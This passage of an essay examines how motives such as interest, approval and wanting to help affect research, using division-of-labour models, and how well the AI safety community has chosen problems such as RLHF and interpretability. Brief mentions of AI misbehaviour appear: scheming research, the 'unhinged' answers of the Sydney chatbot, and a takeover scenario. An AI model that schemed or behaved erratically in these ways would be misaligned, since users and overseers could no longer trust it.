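Amabile and her colleagues got mixed results when they measured interest instead. In a 1986 experiment, schoolchildren made collages, told stories and solved puzzles, and teachers rated their creativity. Children who said they were interested were not reliably more creative at any of these. Children who chose to spend free time on the task a week later had told more creative stories, but had not made better collages or solved the puzzles more creatively. In another experiment, students who enjoyed making a collage made more creative ones, but students who said they were interested or motivated did not. Cerasoli and colleagues' data include correlations of 0.32 for the children and 0.27 for the students, which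 don't show these differences. Amabile's team also warned that the students might have enjoyed making the collage because it turned out well.

The results of the studies closest to research also conflict. Grant and Berry list a study of scientists that found no significant relationship between intrinsic motivation and supervisors' ratings of creativity, and a study of research and development staff that found one. At a chemical company, intrinsic motivation predicted supervisors' ratings but not the number of creative research reports that people wrote.

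Grant and Berry suggest that intrinsic motivation mainly draws people towards novelty. This would explain why it predicts creativity more consistently in art and writing than in business problems, where an idea also has to be useful. Interest would then help more with originality than with relevance, as Benson-Tilsen's defence of play also seemed to imply. However, Grant and Berry didn't collect separate ratings of novelty and usefulness, so they couldn't test this.

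A larger study of people with research training gives more reason to think that interest helps. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) followed 1,707 scientists and engineers with PhDs who worked in private companies, using two waves of a survey by the US National Science Foundation. In 2001 they rated the importance of seven features of a job, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors in the previous five years. People whose combined score for intellectual challenge and independence was roughly half a point higher (one standard deviation) had 19 per cent more applications.

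Longer working hours don't seem to explain why people who like a challenge file more applications. The model predicted 87 per cent more applications for someone working 59 hours a week than for someone working 40, but taking hours into account barely changed the figure for challenge and independence. Sauermann and Cohen think people who like a challenge may choose different projects or think about problems differently, though they didn't directly measure how people thought.

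Differences between companies don't explain the effect of wanting challenge and independence either. When Sauermann and Cohen compared people within the same company, the effect fell only slightly. It fell by about a third when they left out the 2.3 per cent of people with more than 20 patent applications. That drop could matter in a young field, where a few unusually productive researchers may account for much of the progress.

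People reported their motives in 2001, well into the five years before the 2003 survey, so some may have come to value challenge because they had already succeeded at it. Sauermann and Cohen checked whether patenting predicted changes in motives between the two surveys, and found that it didn't. Motives were also fairly stable, with 77 per cent of people giving challenge the same score both times.

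That stability makes the result harder to apply to a change of topic. The survey measured what people want from a job in general, not how interesting they found their current problem. The result suggests that a fellowship might benefit from admitting people who like hard problems, but it can't show what happens when such a person gives up a hard problem she chose for another hard problem that her community prefers.

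Self-Determination Theory's *Adam M. Grant* lists a 2019 paper by Grant and Jihae Shin on how intrinsic motivation in one task can reduce performance in others. A researcher who loves inventing methods might, for instance, do a poor job of the dull checks that would show whether the methods work. The page also lists a 2017 paper on how working for one's family can make up for a lack of intrinsic motivation, so interest may not be the only motive that keeps people working well.

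### Judges, money and room to fail

In 1979, Amabile published the experiment closest to Turner's worry about upvotes. College women made collages, and some expected their work to be evaluated. According to Grant and Berry's summary, those who didn't expect evaluation reported more intrinsic motivation, and artists judged their collages to be more creative.

A later experiment by Christina Shalley and Jill Perry-Smith suggests that the kind of evaluation matters. Students solved two business problems while expecting an evaluation that would either give them useful information or control what they did. Those who expected information were more motivated, and expert judges rated their solutions as more creative. If this carries over to research, a mentor's detailed comments might help a researcher even when a score on a forum would distract her. But intrinsic motivation did not predict creativity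 in this experiment, so the benefit may have come from something else, such as thinking harder about what makes a good answer.

*Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, a later review by Amabile, gives examples of social pressure. The examinations at Albert Einstein's militaristic school almost ended his interest in science, and the writers Sylvia Plath and Thomas Wolfe never escaped the fear of disappointing their public. But all three did outstanding work, and a reader could find other famous people who seem to have thrived on attention.

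Rewards affect quality and quantity differently. Cerasoli and colleagues combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate how well each motive predicts performance when the other stays the same.

| Measure of performance | Intrinsic motivation | Financial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The figures are standardised effects, so someone with intrinsic motivation one standard deviation above average would score about a third of a standard deviation higher on quality. Paying people seems to increase the amount of work they do but barely improve its quality. If approval works like money, a community that rewards publications should expect more papers but little improvement in them.

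But approval may not work like money. Cerasoli and colleagues define incentives to include praise and recognition, while the estimates in the table come from studies of financial rewards. A researcher who wants colleagues to admire her work has a reason to make it good, at least if they can tell good work from bad. The earlier complaint about AI safety was partly that researchers in the field can't, because it lacks agreed standards.

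Incentives may also do less harm when they depend only loosely on results. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.45 where incentives were indirect, as with a fixed salary, and 0.30 where they rewarded performance directly, as with a bonus for each sale. But only eight samples had indirect incentives, and their results varied so much that the true difference could be small.

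In Sauermann and Cohen's study of industrial scientists, people who cared more about salary also had more patent applications, by about 16 per cent for each standard deviation. This doesn't fit the view that wanting money spoils creative work. Counting applications measures quantity more than quality, so this could be the pattern that Cerasoli and colleagues found. But caring about salary also predicted how many patents companies had licensed or turned into products, which is at least a rough sign of value, and so did the combined motive of challenge and independence. The effect of the salary motive fell by almost half when Sauermann and Cohen compared people within the same company, perhaps because some companies pay for patents and attract people who want that money.

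Among people doing basic or applied research, each standard deviation increase in the desire for a secure job went with about 10 per cent fewer patent applications. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that people who want security may choose safer projects. Someone on a short AI safety grant could have the same reason to do so, whether the problem was her own idea or her funder's. Recognition from other researchers, the motive that matters most here, was not among the seven job features that people rated in the survey.

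Economists have also studied freedom in academic science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, working paper 2009, final version 2011) compared investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the paper, the institute tolerates early failure and gives its investigators a lot of room to experiment. NIH grants come with short review cycles, results that the scientist has to define in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal.

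The economists followed the work of 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes institute had begun to support between 1993 and 1995, tracking them through 2006, according to the blog of the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). They compared changes in these investigators' output over time with changes in the output of NIH scientists, giving more weight to NIH scientists with similar records. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

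This is probably the best evidence that working conditions affect important research over many years. The researchers weren't assigned at random, though. The institute chooses people it expects to do well, and it may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. "High-impact" also depends on what other scientists choose to cite, so it is itself a measure of approval.

The study is often relevant to arguments about curiosity, but it didn't measure anybody's motives. The scientists differed in how much time they had and what happened if they failed. A researcher who takes her problem from the AI safety community could work on it for years under Howard Hughes terms, while someone following curiosity on a six-month grant would have to show results almost immediately. The lesson is clearer for funders than for researchers choosing a motive. Azoulay advised rewarding "future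 performance, not performance today".

### Wanting to help

Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe want to help other people, and Grant and Berry studied that motive. They first studied 90 security officers at a military base in the north-western United States. The officers reported how much they enjoyed their work and how much they wanted to help others through it. Nine months later, their supervisors rated how creative the officers had been since, for example in planning for unexpected threats or covering a large area with few staff.

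Enjoyment was associated with creativity only among officers who also wanted to help. Among those with a strong wish to help, one standard deviation more enjoyment was associated with a creativity rating about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Among those with a weak wish to help, the difference was 0.01 points. The differences at the water treatment plant were nearly the same, at 0.45 points and zero. The wish to help did not reliably predict creativity by itself in either workplace.

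Supervisors might just like employees who are both keen and kind, so Grant and Berry also ran an experiment with 100 students. They offered each student a choice between a music study that past participants had supposedly found fun and a recording study that they had found boring. Everyone chose the music study. They told half the students that they had got their choice, and the other half that it was full and they would have to do the boring one. In fact, both groups did the same task, suggesting ways for a local band to earn more money. Half of each group read that the band's sales had fallen by 92 per cent and its members were struggling to feed their families. The others read that sales had fallen by 7 per cent and the members had successful careers in business and law.

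Two people familiar with the music industry rated the creativity of the ideas from 1 to 7, without knowing who wrote them or what the experiment was about. The average ratings were as follows.

| | Band comfortable | Band in need |
|---|---|---|
| "Boring" task, choice refused | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| "Interesting" task, choice granted | 3.81 | 4.96 |

Giving students the task they had chosen raised the rating by 0.85 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) when the band needed help, but made no significant difference when the band was comfortable. Knowing that the band was desperate had almost no effect on the rating for students who thought they were doing the boring task.

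This result partly supports each side in the AI safety dispute. Critics can point to the top row, where a good cause did not make up for an unwanted task. The experiment combined boredom with being denied a choice, so it can't show which of them mattered, but a researcher who has given up a problem she loves for an approved one may well experience both. The left-hand column helps supporters, because interest without a cause produced unremarkable results there. On this evidence, it is best to be interested in a problem and also care about the people a solution would help.

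Grant and Berry's explanation is that people who want to help try harder to see things from others' point of view, which lets them pick out the useful ideas among the novel ones. In both studies that measured it, taking others' perspective accounted statistically for the effect of wanting to help. Students could imagine fairly easily what a struggling band would find useful. Taking the perspective of everyone a future AI might harm is much harder, and Grant and Berry expect the benefit to weaken when people have little contact with those they are helping. An AI safety researcher might instead take the perspective of somebody she can talk to, such as a mentor or funder. Her ideas would then become more useful to that person, but this would make them more relevant only if that person is right about what matters.

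Grant and Berry also distinguish the wish to help from the wish to fit in. They cite Jack Goncalo and Barry Staw's finding that groups with collectivist values were less creative, and suggest that such values lead people to suppress unusual ideas to meet others' expectations. This distinction is close to the one between top-down and social motivation, and it suggests that the mathematician who left number theory to reduce AI risk has a better motive than someone who wants to keep her place among friends. But Grant and Berry acknowledge that people may want to help others partly to remain members of a group they value. In a community organised around preventing a catastrophe, working to prevent it is also the way to belong, and people may not know which motive they are acting on.

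These three studies are limited evidence because they were small and the crucial result in each only just reached statistical significance, with a probability of about 3 or 4 per cent that chance alone would produce a result as large. A larger replication by other researchers would be more persuasive than the agreement among the three. Grant and Berry also say it is not yet known whether their findings apply to the natural sciences.

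Sauermann and Cohen's results for industrial scientists neither confirm nor contradict the pattern. Scientists who cared more about contributing to society had about as many patent applications as others. This is consistent with Grant and Berry's studies, in which the wish to help mattered only in combination with interest. Sauermann and Cohen's main models estimate the effect of each motive separately, so they would miss such a combination. Patents are also a poor measure of what a public-spirited scientist might achieve, because a company has little reason to patent a warning that its product is unsafe.

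An earlier version by Sauermann and Cohen used 2003 data on more than 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers, and also found that different motives had different effects. It adds data, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same researchers and relies on similar survey questions.

### A problem somebody else has chosen

In the experiments, the experimenter chose the problem. Nobody asked whether a collage was worth making, or whether the band deserved help more than another band. The scientists in the two field studies had more say over their work, but patents and citations don't show whether they picked the problems that mattered most. In Grant and Berry's studies, "useful" meant useful to an employer or a band. The results are therefore some evidence about originality and the quality of execution, but almost none about relevance, which is the community's main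 reason for telling people what to work on.

Whether a researcher should work on an approved problem could easily depend on how important the problem is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her work is 20 per cent worse on an approved problem than on one she loves, and that its value is its quality multiplied by the importance of the problem. If the approved problem is twice as important, she does 60 per cent more good by working on it (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). If it is only a tenth more important, she does 12 per cent less (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). Studies of motivation can help to estimate the 20 per cent, but judging the importance of the problems requires another method.

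The experiments were also too short to show what happens to someone who works out of duty for years. A student can put up with a boring task for an afternoon, but that is very different from the two years of duty one of Benson-Tilsen's readers described. Duty could also turn into interest, if a researcher takes up a topic because it is important and becomes fascinated once she understands it. An experiment that records her motive only on the first day would attribute her later success to duty.

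A fellowship could learn more than these studies did by asking its fellows why they chose their topics, at the start and again each year, using questions like Grant and Berry's. Later, reviewers who hadn't seen the answers could rate the fellows' papers separately for soundness, originality and relevance. The comparison would still not be randomized, and some reviewers would have to come from outside the AI safety community, since those inside it might rate a paper as relevant simply because they approve of its topic.

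## Whether shared priorities help or harm a field

A researcher may do more good by moving to a problem twice as important as her own, even if she works less well there, but only if few others make the same move. The first people to work on a problem usually try the most promising ideas, so the hundredth has to look for something they missed. If everyone in a community relies on the same estimate of what matters, the community may do worse than one whose members disagree, even if each person chooses sensibly.

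### Why some people should work on the less likely theory

The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a story about eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists had believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier was arguing for a new theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49, and that an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to the new theory once the news has spread. Each is being rational, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because, with the evidence so evenly balanced, it should have people working on both theories.

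In one real case, from the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher allows that du Toit may have been irrational to do this, but thinks geology was better off for it. He says much the same about Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston after almost everyone else had given it up. Priestley was wrong, so the argument doesn't rely only on dissenters who turned out to be right.

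Kitcher then builds a model in which chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. The chance that a method works rises with the number of people using it, up to a limit that depends on the method. In the simplest version, with *n* people, it is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the limit and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Each new person adds less than the one before. If every chemist picks the method with the better chance, nobody tries the other one, and the community fails whenever the neglected method was the one that would have worked.

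With *N* chemists and limits *p*₁ and *p*₂, the best number of people for the more promising method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*), where *k* is how quickly the methods respond to extra people. Some people should therefore use the less promising method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*. A community should spread out if it is large, if methods respond quickly to extra people, or if the methods are about equally promising.

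### Ten researchers and two programmes

A small example with invented numbers shows how different motives would distribute people. Ten researchers can each join programme A or programme B. With *n* people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each new person halves the gap between a programme's chance of success and its upper limit. The programmes succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Kitcher instead assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed.

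| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.098 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

Everyone agrees that A is better, but putting all ten people on it gives a 0.60 chance of success, compared with 0.71 for the best split, six and four. The tenth person on A adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Moving that person to B raises the community's chance by 6 points.

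Now suppose the researchers care only about credit, and the members of a successful programme share its credit equally. A person's expected credit is then the programme's chance of success divided by the number of people in it. When all ten are on A, each expects 0.060, and anyone who moves to B alone expects 0.15, so people start to leave. They stop when seven are on A and three are on B. At that point, moving from A to B would lower a person's expected credit from 0.085 to 0.070, and moving from B to A would lower it from 0.088 to 0.075. Researchers who pursue only credit therefore give the community a 0.70 chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

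If people want approval, and everyone who joins A gets it in full, all ten join A and the chance drops to 0.60. A social motive can therefore spread effort out when people have to share a reward, or concentrate it when each person's reward is the same however many receive it. In AI safety, fellowship places and grants are limited, so people who want them find a popular topic less attractive as it gets crowded. Upvotes and the good opinion of friends aren't limited in this way, so wanting them doesn't give people the same reason to avoid a crowded topic.

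Researchers who follow their curiosity do surprisingly well in this example. If the ten researchers' tastes have nothing to do with importance, so that each is equally likely to choose A or B, the average chance of success is 0.69. But some may be curious about things that help with neither programme. If on average a third choose A, a third choose B and a third choose something useless, the chance is 0.63, which is still higher than if everyone worked on A. If half choose something useless and the rest divide evenly between A and B, it falls to 0.57. Critics of approved goals can therefore accept that many curious researchers will work on the wrong things, as long as it isn't too many.

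A top-down motive can either concentrate researchers or spread them out. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe will join programme A if she asks which programme is more important. If she asks where one more person would add most, and can see that seven people have joined A and two have joined B, she will join B. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a LessWrong post, makes a related objection to Kitcher. It argues that honest truth-seekers faced with odds of 51 to 49 would suspend judgement and explore both theories, and that a neglected theory would attract them because it leaves more to discover. Kitcher accepts that scientists who put the community's success first might spread out, but he was asking how well less altruistic people could do.

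These results depend on how fast returns diminish. Suppose each new person closes only a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit instead of half. With ten people, putting everyone on A is then the best choice and gives a chance of 0.39. With a hundred people, putting everyone on A gives 0.60, while a nearly even split gives 0.72. A very small field may therefore be right to concentrate on its best idea, but the case for doing so weakens as the field grows. AI safety has more than doubled in size since 2022, so advice that suited the field then may be out of date.

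### Rewarding whoever is first

Scientific credit usually follows the priority rule, under which the first person or team to make a discovery gets nearly all the recognition and those who were about to make it get little. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this helps society allocate researchers among programmes efficiently, since a second success usually adds little to the first. As Romero explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Strevens compares the rule with a scheme that rewards every programme for its expected value. Both schemes spread researchers across programmes, but the priority rule draws more of them to the most promising one because it rewards only the winner.

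Whether this extra pull helps depends on where people would have gone without it. In the example, suppose that each programme is equally likely to be first if both succeed, and that the members of the winning team share the credit equally. People then settle at eight and two instead of seven and three, and the chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.69. The same pull would help a community that had sent too many people to weak programmes.

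*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes another scheme that Strevens considers, which rewards researchers according to how much each one raises their own programme's chance of success. With the invented numbers, researchers would split either six and four or five and five between the two programmes, which is about as good as possible. But somebody would have to know how much each researcher contributes, and people in AI safety often disagree about whether a programme contributes anything.

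Strevens's condition that a second success adds little may also not hold in AI safety. Suppose one method catches 90 per cent of dangerous behaviour, and a second method also catches 90 per cent but its failures are independent of the first's. The second would catch nine-tenths of what the first missed, raising the total to 99 per cent. A community that admires only the first team would then give researchers too little reason to join the second.

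Romero objects that a discovery benefits society only if it is real, but journals award priority when they publish a result, before anyone has repeated the experiment. He cites a 2015 attempt to repeat published psychology findings, in which about 39 per cent held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen reported in 2012 that they could confirm only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer papers, and that other researchers had cited the unconfirmed papers about as often as the confirmed ones. These figures are old and come from other fields, but they show that a reward can spread researchers well across new projects while giving hardly any of them a reason to check the results.

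Some projects also need several people before they have any chance of working. Kitcher studies a version of his model in which returns are low at first, rise quickly once enough people have joined, and then level off. In this version, a large community can get stuck on the popular method, because one person who leaves it achieves nothing alone. In the ten-person example, suppose B has no chance with fewer than three people. Nobody will then switch from A to B on their own, but if three people switch together, each expects 0.088 in credit instead of 0.060.

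Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem because their students move with them, so some local autocracy makes a community more flexible. An AI safety organisation that hires four people for an unfashionable project, or a funder that pays for a whole team, could do the same. Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) makes the point more broadly, arguing that institutions, and not only an invisible hand, affect how researchers divide their work. For a fellow who wants to work on an illegible problem, finding an employer may therefore matter more than courage.

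### Knowing what colleagues do and what they conclude

In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, everyone knows how many people are working on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens without this knowledge by simulating 500 scientists on a 35-by-35 grid, where distance stands for how easily two people communicate. The two available projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist looked at what others within a certain distance were doing, then chose the project to which their own work would add the most.

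When the scientists could see everyone, more of them worked on the harder project, which was the best use of so many people. When they could see only 12 units away, which covers a little over a third of the grid, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg also found that small communities do best by concentrating on the easier project. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues seems to choose as if she belonged to a small community, and when everyone does this, a large community neglects work it has enough people to do.

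A newcomer to AI safety may know what her cohort and mentor are doing but not what the rest of the field is doing, so she could join a crowded programme while trying to find a neglected one. A public list of who is working on what, and roughly how many people each project has, would help her without changing her motives.

However, close contact also spreads conclusions, which can be harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five researchers each try a new method three times. It works 60 per cent of the time, and a researcher drops it if it fails in most of the trials she knows about. If the five keep their results to themselves, each has a 35 per cent chance of dropping the method, and there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that they all do. If they pool their fifteen trials, they all reach the same verdict, and there is a 21 per cent chance that all five drop the method, leaving nobody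 who is still using it and could discover the mistake.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled this effect in networks where researchers learn from their neighbours. Groups with fewer connections can settle on the better method more often, but they take longer. The five researchers would face a similar trade-off. If the method really works only 40 per cent of the time, there is a 79 per cent chance that all five abandon it when they pool. Without pooling, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one carries on with it.

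If each of the five had tried the method thirty times, their combined results would have misled them less than 1 per cent of the time. Pooling is dangerous only when a small group has little evidence, the methods are hard to tell apart, and people stop testing whichever one looks worse. Much of AI safety could meet these conditions, because nobody can yet test a method on the future systems it is meant for. Where experiments on current models are cheap and give clear results, researchers have more to gain from sharing results quickly.

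The researchers in Zollman's model follow the evidence they have, while those in James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor's models also prefer to do what their neighbours do. This preference generally makes a community worse at reaching an accurate consensus and can leave it permanently split, though the outcome depends on who is in contact with whom. In Turner's account of his PhD, the wish for approval changed beliefs, but it can also change what researchers do without changing what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks method B is 4 percentage points more likely to work than method A, but her friends use A and agreeing with them is worth 5 points to her. She will use A, and her friends will never see the results that might have changed their minds. If she thought B was 20 points better, she would use it anyway. Conformity does most damage where the difference between methods looks small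 or the consequences of a wrong choice are felt only much later.

None of these models was built to describe AI safety, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse their results. O'Connor's survey *Modelling Scientific Communities* (2023) argues that most such models are best used together with empirical methods and other kinds of theory. The models can show that a shared motive might harm a field even if all its members are sensible. Finding out whether it has harmed AI safety requires looking at how concentrated the field is.

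### How far researchers agree

*Big Picture AI Safety* offers some evidence about agreement in the field, from 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews describe the field as it was then, and both it and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The interviewer had expected less disagreement, and thought the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

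If members make the same mistake as outsiders, some of them may be keeping quiet about doubts that many colleagues share. The interviews can't show this, because nobody asked the participants to guess how their colleagues would answer. A survey could test this directly by asking researchers for both their own view and their estimate of the average view.

The interviewer looked for a variety of opinions, which would exaggerate disagreement. But everyone interviewed took the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, which would hide some disagreement. The interviewer also asked participants to avoid deferring to others, so they may have shown more independence in the interviews than they do when choosing projects. Four of them said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves, and one suspected that many were deferring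 without realising it.

Agreement can also come from evidence. Nine participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the community had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments about risk, and four made a similar complaint about its research. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier theoretical work, saying there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought that once such models existed, the best work was all empirical. A field that moves from theory to experiments for this reason looks the same from outside as one in which everybody copies a few leaders.

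Another participant, Daniel Filan, gave a reason to worry even about agreement based on evidence. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was the most exciting advance, many people expected the first generally intelligent AI to look like it. They later expected it to look like a language model. Two of those who favoured language models argued for concentrating on them regardless of the forecast, because researchers can study only systems that exist. That is a good argument for most people, but if everyone acts on it, nobody will be prepared for a different kind of system.

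### Whether the field is too insular

Eight of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the AI safety community was too insular. They mentioned poor relations with people who work on AI ethics, little contact with academia, and a neglect of social science. In a 2024 paper on the field's epistemic culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. This could explain how shared beliefs spread and last, but they didn't measure how much narrower the research is as a result.

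Transformer's article on insularity reports that researchers and funders live and work close together, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These practices all save time, but they also favour people who already agree with the group about what good work looks like.

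The article's main example of concentrated effort is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. According to Transformer, language processing researchers have also been frustrated that newcomers to interpretability have little to do with mainstream academic venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe pointed out in 2024 that the field's popularity had also drawn in academics, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. By the end of 2025, however, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from some of this work, which suggests that the community was not merely following its leaders, unless the leaders also prompted this change.

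Insularity may also affect how researchers interpret their results. A paper on AI scheming research, quoted in Transformer, argues that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of people who already expect very powerful AI soon and who may read too much into ambiguous cases. It compares this with research on ape language about fifty years ago. The claim about overlap is an impression rather than a count, though it would be fairly easy to check from the papers. Even if it is correct, the overlap would not be surprising, since the first people to study a danger are usually those who believe in it.

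One commenter on the Transformer article thought its criticism was a few years out of date, because training programmes that once recruited mostly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities now look elsewhere, for instance by advertising on LinkedIn. Another noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had held a conference for academics and run a £15 million grant scheme that could fund only half the projects it wanted to support. This commenter also said that most MATS fellows publish at a major conference. If so, habits have changed since 2023, when David Krueger reported that AI safety researchers outside universities often gave him reasons for not publishing in such places, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

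The commenter who called the criticism out of date also noted that companies, government institutes, start-ups, non-profits and universities now do AI safety research, and called the variety of approaches "truly astounding". The variety of approaches matters more here than the variety of employers, since ten people at ten kinds of organisation could all be working on programme A. But nobody in the discussion counted how many people work on each approach. The same commenter doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. The commenter may be right, but a field can be less insular than academia and still have too many people working on the same approach.

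Another reader of Transformer thought that insularity was necessary for speed and that interfering with it would stop progress. In this reader's view, academics do only incremental work because grant committees approve nothing else. This complaint is also about approval, and it gives AI safety researchers a reason to be wary of any committee, including their own. Someone who runs an AI safety programme took the opposite view, saying that the community emphasizes fast progress within its existing approach too much and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

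### When one funder pays for most of the work

Concentration is easiest to measure in funding. A standard method is to square each funder's share of spending, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. Using Manifund's figures, in which Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money in both years, that number is about 1.9 for 2025 and an expected 3.0 for 2026, so the field still has few independent sources of money.

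A dominant funder can still support different kinds of research. Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who can assign every scientist to a project, and who would choose the six-and-four split that people seeking approval fail to reach. Coefficient Giving is AI safety's closest equivalent. It could deliberately support neglected approaches and fund enough people to give them a chance. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so it has at least paid for criticism of the community it supports.

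When a single funder dominates a field, its mistakes affect everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any funder has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a good programme. With only one funder, the programme gets nothing 20 per cent of the time, whereas three funders judging independently all overlook it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if the three ask the same people for advice, they may all overlook it almost as often as one would.

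## How well the AI safety community has chosen its problems

A newcomer who works on what the AI safety community approves of relies on the community to approve of the right things. RLHF, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations are three of its past choices that are old enough to check. In each case, it helps to know who approved of the work and when, why people began it, what it produced and what people think of it now.

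### How a safety method became part of a product

Around 2018, safety researchers were discussing three proposals for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. Paul Christiano wanted to combine many copies of a model that imitates people into a more capable system. Geoffrey Irving favoured debate between AI systems, and Jan Leike wanted to train AI assistants to help people rate the work of a stronger AI. According to *What just happened?*, all three researchers justified reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step towards these proposals. Work on RLHF began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved on to language models and led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions better.

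Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Christiano's proposal hid the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies, but a commenter reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked the RLHF research. Another commenter clarified that the praise was for a follow-up paper on summarising text, mainly because its researchers had expected answers to get worse when a model trained too hard on a prediction of human ratings, and had measured when this happened. Ngo called Yudkowsky's praise surprising and said it might move him a bit from thinking that RLHF had gone wrong in a predictable way towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet.

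The work produced chatbots. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot which its paper presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but that a real chatbot turned out to need it. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd, since Anthropic had to build the assistant before there was anything to align.

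Researchers mostly never developed the more ambitious methods that were supposed to follow RLHF. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising very capable systems, and says neither made much progress. He says researchers at Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of finding principled ways for people to do it.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends Christiano's decision to work on RLHF before debate. If researchers had tried debate first and it had worked, they wouldn't have known whether the arguing had helped or whether human ratings alone would have been enough. Trying the simple method first is ordinary scientific practice. This is a good answer to the objection that RLHF was a strange place to start, but it doesn't explain why so few people went on to the next step.

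Ngo's explanation is that the community accepted increasingly indirect justifications. In his early theoretical work, Christiano tried to solve the hard part of alignment. RLHF was supposed to help people do that kind of work later. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, then argued for larger models partly because they would help with alignment research such as RLHF. If each step in such an argument had a 50 per cent chance of being right (an invented number), work two steps away from the problem would have only a 25 per cent chance of helping, but it would affect capabilities either way.

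### What would have happened without RLHF

Ngo quotes and disputes Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to copy examples of good dialogue. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, where people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

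Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised this defence, and Ngo says Habryka explained well why its arguments are suspect. Ngo also cites OpenAI's tests, in which raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion that had learned from examples without RLHF. He adds that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had no RLHF training and produced "fairly unhinged" answers.

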